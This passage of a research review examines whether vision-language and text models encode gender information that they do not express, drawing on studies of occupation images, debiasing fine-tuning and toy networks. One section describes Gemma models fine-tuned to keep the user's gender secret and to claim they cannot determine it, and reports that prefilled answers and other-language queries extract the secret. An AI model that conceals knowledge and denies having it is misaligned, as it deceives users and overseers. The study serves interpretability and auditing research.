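Another method in the same comparison, which removes a gender direction from the prompt by projection, had a much larger effect with Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising the skew to 99.76%. Results from prompts that named a gender show that this skew was toward men. When the prompt asked for a woman, the labelling model classified 99.6% of the pictures as male, while almost every request for a man succeeded. The generator may have defaulted to male figures once it lost the information about gender, though damaged pictures that the labelling model classifies as "male" by default could also contribute. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same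 projection gave a lower skew than SAE Debias (76.57% against 82.53%) but produced far more pictures of the wrong gender.

A test for a suppressor would ablate one feature at a time and generate each pair of pictures, with and without the ablation, from the same random noise. It would count men, women and people of unclear gender separately. Prompts such as "a person in a hazmat suit, seen from behind" would leave room for gendered pictures to increase. A matching set of prompts without gender cues would show how much of that increase could come from the model falling back on its defaults.

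## Gender that models encode but do not express

Several studies report that models encode gender information that doesn't appear in their text, so ablating a suppressor feature might release it. Showing that a suppressor keeps this information out of the text is harder, because a signal can also weaken, be outweighed by a stronger one, or end up where no later layer reads it.

### Pictures of workers whose gender is hidden

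Marin-Llobet and colleagues used an image generator to make more than 800 pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or turned away. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. Four VLMs then answered two questions about each picture: what the person was doing, and whether the person was male or female, as a one-word guess.

The two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender when describing what the person was doing. LLaVA mentioned it in a minority of its answers and usually chose male, including for 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners. When they had to guess, all four models mostly answered "male". The table gives the percentage of "female" guesses for seven of the occupations.

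| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 7% | 37 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Florist | 66% | 15 | 17 | 12 | 18 |
| Nurse | 87% | 67 | 65 | 42 | 53 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 12 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 60 | 53 | 27 | 47 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 88 | 80 | 60 | 88 |

Several occupations with a mostly female workforce got a majority of "male" guesses, but none with a mostly male workforce got a majority of "female" guesses. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to explain its reasoning for a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and then guessed male.

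A male default can't be the whole explanation, because every model guessed "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers. Something else in the pictures must have influenced the answers.

### Measuring gender at the image tokens

To find out what the models encode, Marin-Llobet and colleagues introduced the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). They take the state of one image token at one layer, convert it into a vector comparable with the model's text embeddings, and find the $k$ closest words in a balanced list of male and female terms. The score is

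$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k(v_t^\ell)} g_i$$

where $v_t^\ell$ is the converted state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of its $k$ nearest words, and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. With $k = 20$, a token near 14 female and 6 male words scores 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of its tokens with the largest absolute scores.

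LALS passed several checks. Pictures without people scored close to zero, and adding a visible man or woman to a scene moved the score in the expected direction at that person's position. Shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal. On the pictures of hidden workers, LALS correlated only moderately (r = 0.52) with a classifier trained on people of visible gender.

Occupations followed three patterns across the layers. For firefighters and construction workers, the score was male from the start and usually became more so. For nurses and makeup artists, the score peaked as female about three quarters of the way through the network, then declined but stayed female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it was moderately female in the middle layers and fell sharply near the end, in several cases becoming male. The models mostly guessed "male" for this last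 group. No occupation with a male score in the middle layers got mostly "female" guesses.

Alignment training did not create the pattern, because the base version of Qwen2-VL, which has had no instruction tuning, showed the same late decline in a milder form. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave the model text alone, naming a mostly female occupation, the female signal grew towards the last layers instead of declining.

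LALS may partly measure the scene rather than the person. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male signal, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female signal of nurses in blue ones. Pink is strongly associated with femininity in our culture, so the model may treat it as evidence about the worker. But if the colour of a hat can change the score, flowers or a classroom could too, even if the model has inferred nothing about the person's gender.

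### Does the late decline cause the male answers?

If the late decline of the female signal produced the male guesses, models with a stronger decline should guess "male" more often. LLaVA had the mildest decline and InternVL2.5 the strongest, yet LLaVA guessed "female" for 12% of pictures on average across the 15 occupations, compared with 18% for InternVL2.5. LLaVA's share was no higher than InternVL2.5's in any occupation. This comparison doesn't support a link, but it doesn't rule one out, because the models differ in many other ways.

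Another reason for doubt is that LALS measures the image tokens, while the model produces its answer at the last text token. Once the last attention heads have read the image tokens, the states of those tokens no longer affect the answer. A signal that fades at the image tokens in the final layers may already have reached the last text token, or may have failed to reach it for an unrelated reason.

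This could also explain why text behaves differently. The state at the word "nurse" has to help predict the next word, which might be "she". Training usually doesn't require a VLM to predict anything at an image token, so it puts less pressure on later layers to preserve gender there. A better way to look for a suppressor of the answer would be to follow the female signal at the last text token, where the model chooses between "male" and "female".

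### Removing and adding the female signal

For the ablation at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, mentioned earlier, Marin-Llobet and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of male words from that of female words and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction $d$ from the state $h_t$ of every image token:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - (h_t \cdot d)\,d$$

The test used 20 pictures for each of seven occupations. LALS fell by about 60–90% for the occupations with a female signal, but this is expected because the direction and the score both come from embeddings of gendered words. The change in the answers is more informative. "Female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses (7 fewer pictures), from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers (4 fewer), from 50% to 40% for librarians (2 fewer) and from 45% to 30% for pilots (3 fewer). Firefighters stayed at 0%.

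The direction at layer 16 acts as a generator of "female" in this article's terms. Ablating it removes the female signal, not whatever might be suppressing that signal, so the ablation could not have released anything that a later filter was blocking. It also removed any male signal along the same direction, but this produced no "female" guesses for firefighters.

In the opposite experiment, Marin-Llobet and colleagues added a female direction, this time derived from pictures of visibly female and visibly male people. They used 30 pictures for each of three occupations that the models encoded as female but mostly called male. At middle layers of Qwen2-VL, increasing the steering strength raised "female" guesses from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA, "female" guesses reached about 97% at a moderate strength, and stronger steering degraded the text. Random vectors of the same length changed the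 answers by only a few points.

Steering at late layers had no effect. This could mean that the answer had already drawn on the image tokens, but the added vector was also smaller relative to the hidden states, whose norms are several times larger in late layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the late-layer filter has not been located.

To test for a suppressor, researchers would have to leave layer 16 intact, remove a candidate feature from a later layer, and check whether "female" guesses rise. They should rise more for preschool teachers than for firefighters. An equal rise for both would suggest that the ablation had only changed the default answer.

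### Gender in text models after fine-tuning

The same question arises for text models trained against bias. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) measured what a model encodes and what it writes on identical prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse". They tested chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B before and after fine-tuning them on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias.

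For the written side, they generated 60 continuations for each of 14 professions, and another language model labelled each one as female, male or neutral. With $n_F$, $n_M$ and $n_N$ the numbers of each label, the bias for profession $e$ is

$$\text{bias}(e) = \frac{n_F - n_M}{n_F + n_M + n_N}$$

They combine these values into a polarisation score, in which $\mu$ is the average bias over all $N$ professions:

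$$\text{Bias}_{\text{pol}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \frac{|\text{bias}(e) - \mu|}{1 + |\mu|}$$

To measure encoded gender, they estimated a gender direction $v_g$ at each layer from pairs such as "she" and "he". They then computed the dot product $h \cdot v_g$, where $h$ is the state at the prompt's last token, and averaged it over the six versions of each prompt. The encoded polarisation is the spread of these averages across professions, divided by the average length of $h$.

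Fine-tuning greatly reduced the written bias. In Llama, the bias for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17. But the encoded polarisation declined only slightly and stayed above the range produced by 200 random directions. The order of the professions also survived, as the fine-tuned model's encoded scores correlated with the original model's written bias about as well as the original model's encoded scores did.

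Bouchouchi and colleagues then told the fine-tuned models to describe the person the way people would have in the 1950s, in line with the gender roles of that time. Polarisation returned to roughly its original level or higher. This confirms that the models can still produce the stereotypes. But they were explicitly told to, so they could have drawn on general knowledge of the period even if nothing had been holding back gendered words.

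They also removed the gender direction from every token at every layer. Polarisation for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08 in the original Llama model and from 0.39 to 0.11 in the fine-tuned model with the 1950s instruction. The direction therefore contributes to stereotyped writing in both models.

However, polarisation doesn't measure how much of the text is gendered. If a model wrote "he" for every profession, every bias value would be −1, as would the average, so polarisation would be zero. The fall from 0.44 to 0.08 could come from neutral text, an even mixture of "he" and "she", or one gender for everyone. Bouchouchi and colleagues chose this measure so that a general preference for one gender would not count as a stereotype, but it can't be used to detect a release of gendered output that affects all professions equally.

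None of these ablations tested for a suppressor. A direct test would use the fine-tuned model with its normal prompts to identify features that became more active after fine-tuning. If one of them suppresses stereotyped output, removing it should move the score for electricians from −0.17 back towards −0.90. This test would require an SAE that works well on the model both before and after fine-tuning.

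Fine-tuning reduced Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading exercises for learners of English, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories. If fine-tuning created a suppressor, that suppressor must be inactive or ineffective in the stories. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the task in other models. Safety-aligned models avoided stereotypes on tasks that resembled bias tests, but still showed stereotyped associations on other tasks. The study measured only outputs, so it does not establish whether a suppressor activates on the test-like tasks or stereotyping is weaker there.

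The gender bias a model encodes can still correlate with the bias in its output after instruction tuning. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared gender stereotypes in the embeddings and outputs of BERT, Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and found the closest match in the chat version (r = 0.55). This is compatible with Bouchouchi and colleagues' finding that written bias was much smaller after fine-tuning, because a correlation reflects whether the same items rank high on both measures, not how strongly the model expresses the bias. In that study, the correlation between encoded and written bias also stayed high after fine-tuning.

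### A model trained to hide the user's gender

Researchers in these studies have to infer what a model encodes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues avoided this problem by training models with a known secret. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 9B to answer as if every user were a woman and another as if every user were a man.

The training set had 500 questions such as "what is the recommended daily iron intake for someone with my characteristics", with answers that suited only one gender. It never directly stated the user's gender. Another 150 examples taught the model to say, when asked directly, that it could not determine the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation so that the user's gender would not dominate the model's activity. The trained models did far better than the original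 on new questions whose answers depended on the user's gender.

To read the secret, they ran an SAE on layer 23 and looked at the tokens where the user wrote words such as "I" and "my". They ranked features by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activation on those tokens and $d_f$ is the share of ordinary text on which it is active. A feature with an average activation of 5 scores about 23 if it is active on 1% of ordinary text, but only 3.5 if it is active on half of it.

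A smaller language model, the auditor, guessed the user's gender from descriptions of the 200 highest-scoring features. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Information given to the auditor | Everyday questions | Direct questions about gender |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 52 | 50 |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 85 | 87 |
| Words closest to the features' directions | 58 | 61 |
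| A new answer, with noise added to the model's state | not tested | 57 |
| A new answer, with its opening words supplied | not tested | 95 |

The features therefore revealed the secret even when the model's output denied knowledge of it. Descriptions of features from the original Gemma model scored only 50%, so the information came from the fine-tuning.

Cywiński and colleagues read the secret from these features but did not remove or steer them, so the model's answers did not change. The gender features probably help the model give advice for a woman or a man, which would make them generators. Removing them should make the advice less specific to gender, and there is no reason to expect the model to start stating the gender openly.

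The words closest to the features' decoder directions were much less useful than the feature descriptions, which usually come from the texts that activate a feature. Many of these features may carry information about gender without directly promoting gendered words. The small auditor may also have struggled with the long word lists, which had 20 words per feature.

Cywiński and colleagues got the models to state the gender by changing the text. They wrote the beginning of the answer themselves, ending with "The gender I've concluded for you is:", and the model usually completed it correctly. In a preliminary test of ten openings, the success rate ranged from 45% to 88% depending on the wording. Adding random noise to the model's state had little effect, so disturbing the model in a general way was not enough to release the answer.

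These models would be a good place to look for a suppressor. Researchers could ablate features that are active when the model declines to answer and check whether it then outputs the gender. The two versions provide a control. If ablation releases the hidden fact, the version trained on women should output "female" and the version trained on men should output "male". If both give the same answer, that answer is probably a default.

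Another model in the study was trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Supplying the start of the answer got the model to reveal the word in only 4% of cases, but the success rate rose when Cywiński and colleagues asked for the word in another language. They conclude that training strongly suppresses the English word. This is the study's best evidence that a particular output is suppressed, though they did not identify a responsible feature. A gender suppressor could be just as specific, making "woman" less likely without affecting "lady" or "she".

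### Toy networks with known suppression

In a large model, neither the hidden signal nor the means of hiding it is fully known. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied both in networks small enough to trace every contribution. Each network compresses 16 numbers into 4 and then tries to reconstruct the original 16:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat x = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

Each number in $x$ is the strength of a made-up feature and is zero 90% of the time. Because 16 features share 4 dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. In the main experiment, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, as male and female would if they were two ends of one axis.

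The arrangement is artificial, but similar ones can arise in training. In a separate set of networks that learned their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 cases when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made each feature slightly rarer, so the increase may not be due to their separation alone.

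To suppress B, Samanta and colleagues trained the network to keep reconstructing its input while penalising any output for B:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{16}\sum_i (\hat x_i - x_i)^2 + \hat x_B^2\Big]$$

They held the encoder $E$ fixed, so the network could suppress its output for B only through the weights and biases of its output layer. Afterwards, that output was almost always zero and distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it at about chance level (AUROC 0.505, averaged over 100 networks).

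They then restored a single number, the bias for B, to its pre-suppression value. The AUROC rose to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false positives, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The remaining weights had still responded to B in the right direction in all 100 networks, but the bias had pushed the response so low that ReLU set it to zero.

Another intervention raised B's output without recovering B. Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU for B with an absolute value, so that negative responses became positive. The output grew, but the AUROC fell to 0.159 because the network now signaled B more strongly when only A was present. It even signaled B for empty inputs. Measuring only inputs containing B would have made this look like a successful recovery. A gender study has the same problem if it reports only that "woman" became more common, so it also has to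 check pictures of visible men and pictures without people.

In another test, raising a word's bias in a small transformer increased the word's average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Samanta and colleagues point out that such an increase follows from the softmax formula whatever the model has learned, so it is not evidence of recovery.

These networks suppress B with a constant bias on every input, rather than with an internal feature that turns on to push B down. An SAE would probably absorb this constant into its decoder bias, which ablating features does not remove. A model could therefore suppress gendered words in a way that ablating SAE features would not reveal.

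Removing B's direction from the hidden state, as the projection experiments above do with gender, also damaged A. The average error for A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. If the directions are not exactly opposite, a linear edit can remove B and preserve A, but it has to amplify some states by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. At −0.9 the factor is 2.3, and at −1 no such edit exists.

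Recovery was less successful in a network with a second trainable layer, where restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In a network that used GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, suppression made B's output very small but left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.851, so an output can be close to zero and still carry nearly all the information.

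### How a signal can fade without a suppressor

When Samanta and colleagues also trained the encoder, B's direction shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer worked. This could have been a result of the penalty on B, so they took the networks with suppressed B and trained them further in three ways:

| Further training | Length of B's direction | AUROC, linear classifier | AUROC, flexible classifier |
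|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Only the other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Only the other 15 outputs, with B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| Only B's output | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

B almost vanished when the networks trained only on the other outputs. It was independent of the other features, so it could not help reconstruct them and only interfered. Training reduced the interference by shrinking B, without any penalty on B's own output. Even then, B was not completely deleted, because a more flexible classifier could still detect it when a linear one could not. Adding a little noise reduced the flexible classifier's accuracy to chance.

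Something similar could happen at a VLM's image tokens. If gender is of little use there in the late layers and interferes with other information, training may have favoured weights that let it fade. This is only an analogy, because B shrank during training, while the female signal fades between layers of a finished model. But B's shrinking shows that a signal can weaken without a feature dedicated to suppressing it.

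Later layers can also dilute a signal without reducing it. Suppose a token's state has length 10 and a component of 2 in the female direction, which gives a cosine of 0.2. If later layers add unrelated content and the length grows to 40, the cosine falls to 0.05 although the female component is still 2. LALS depends on which words are closest by cosine, so it could fall towards zero. Reporting $h_t \cdot d$ as well would show whether the female component had shrunk. Dilution is a plausible explanation for LLaVA, where the signal only approached zero. It is less convincing for the models in which the score became male, since unrelated content should not favour male words.

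A growing male signal would explain that change. The female component could stay the same while later layers add evidence for "male" until it outweighs the female component in the forced choice. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that the male signal does grow in mostly male occupations. LALS can't show which signal changed because it combines both in a single score.

Later layers probably use the female signal, because removing it at layer 16 reduced the number of "female" guesses, though they may use only part of it. The ablation changed the answer for 7 of 20 nurses, and the scene or the model's default could have determined many of the other answers.

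A measure of encoded gender may also overstate how much there is to release. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that alignment made Llama 3 70B less biased on explicit questions about race but increased its implicit associations between "black" and negative words. The paper suggests that, in ambiguous contexts, the aligned model represents "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. If so, the model isn't suppressing a racial judgement in those contexts, because it hasn't represented race. Similarly, a picture of a florist could score as female because of the flowers, even if the model hasn't represented the florist as a woman.

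An active suppressor would leave more specific evidence than a fading score. It would be a feature in the late layers that is more active when the middle layers encode "female" and that lowers the logit of "female" relative to unrelated words at the answer position. Ablating it should raise that logit most for pictures with the strongest female signal in the middle layers, and have little effect on pictures with no such signal.
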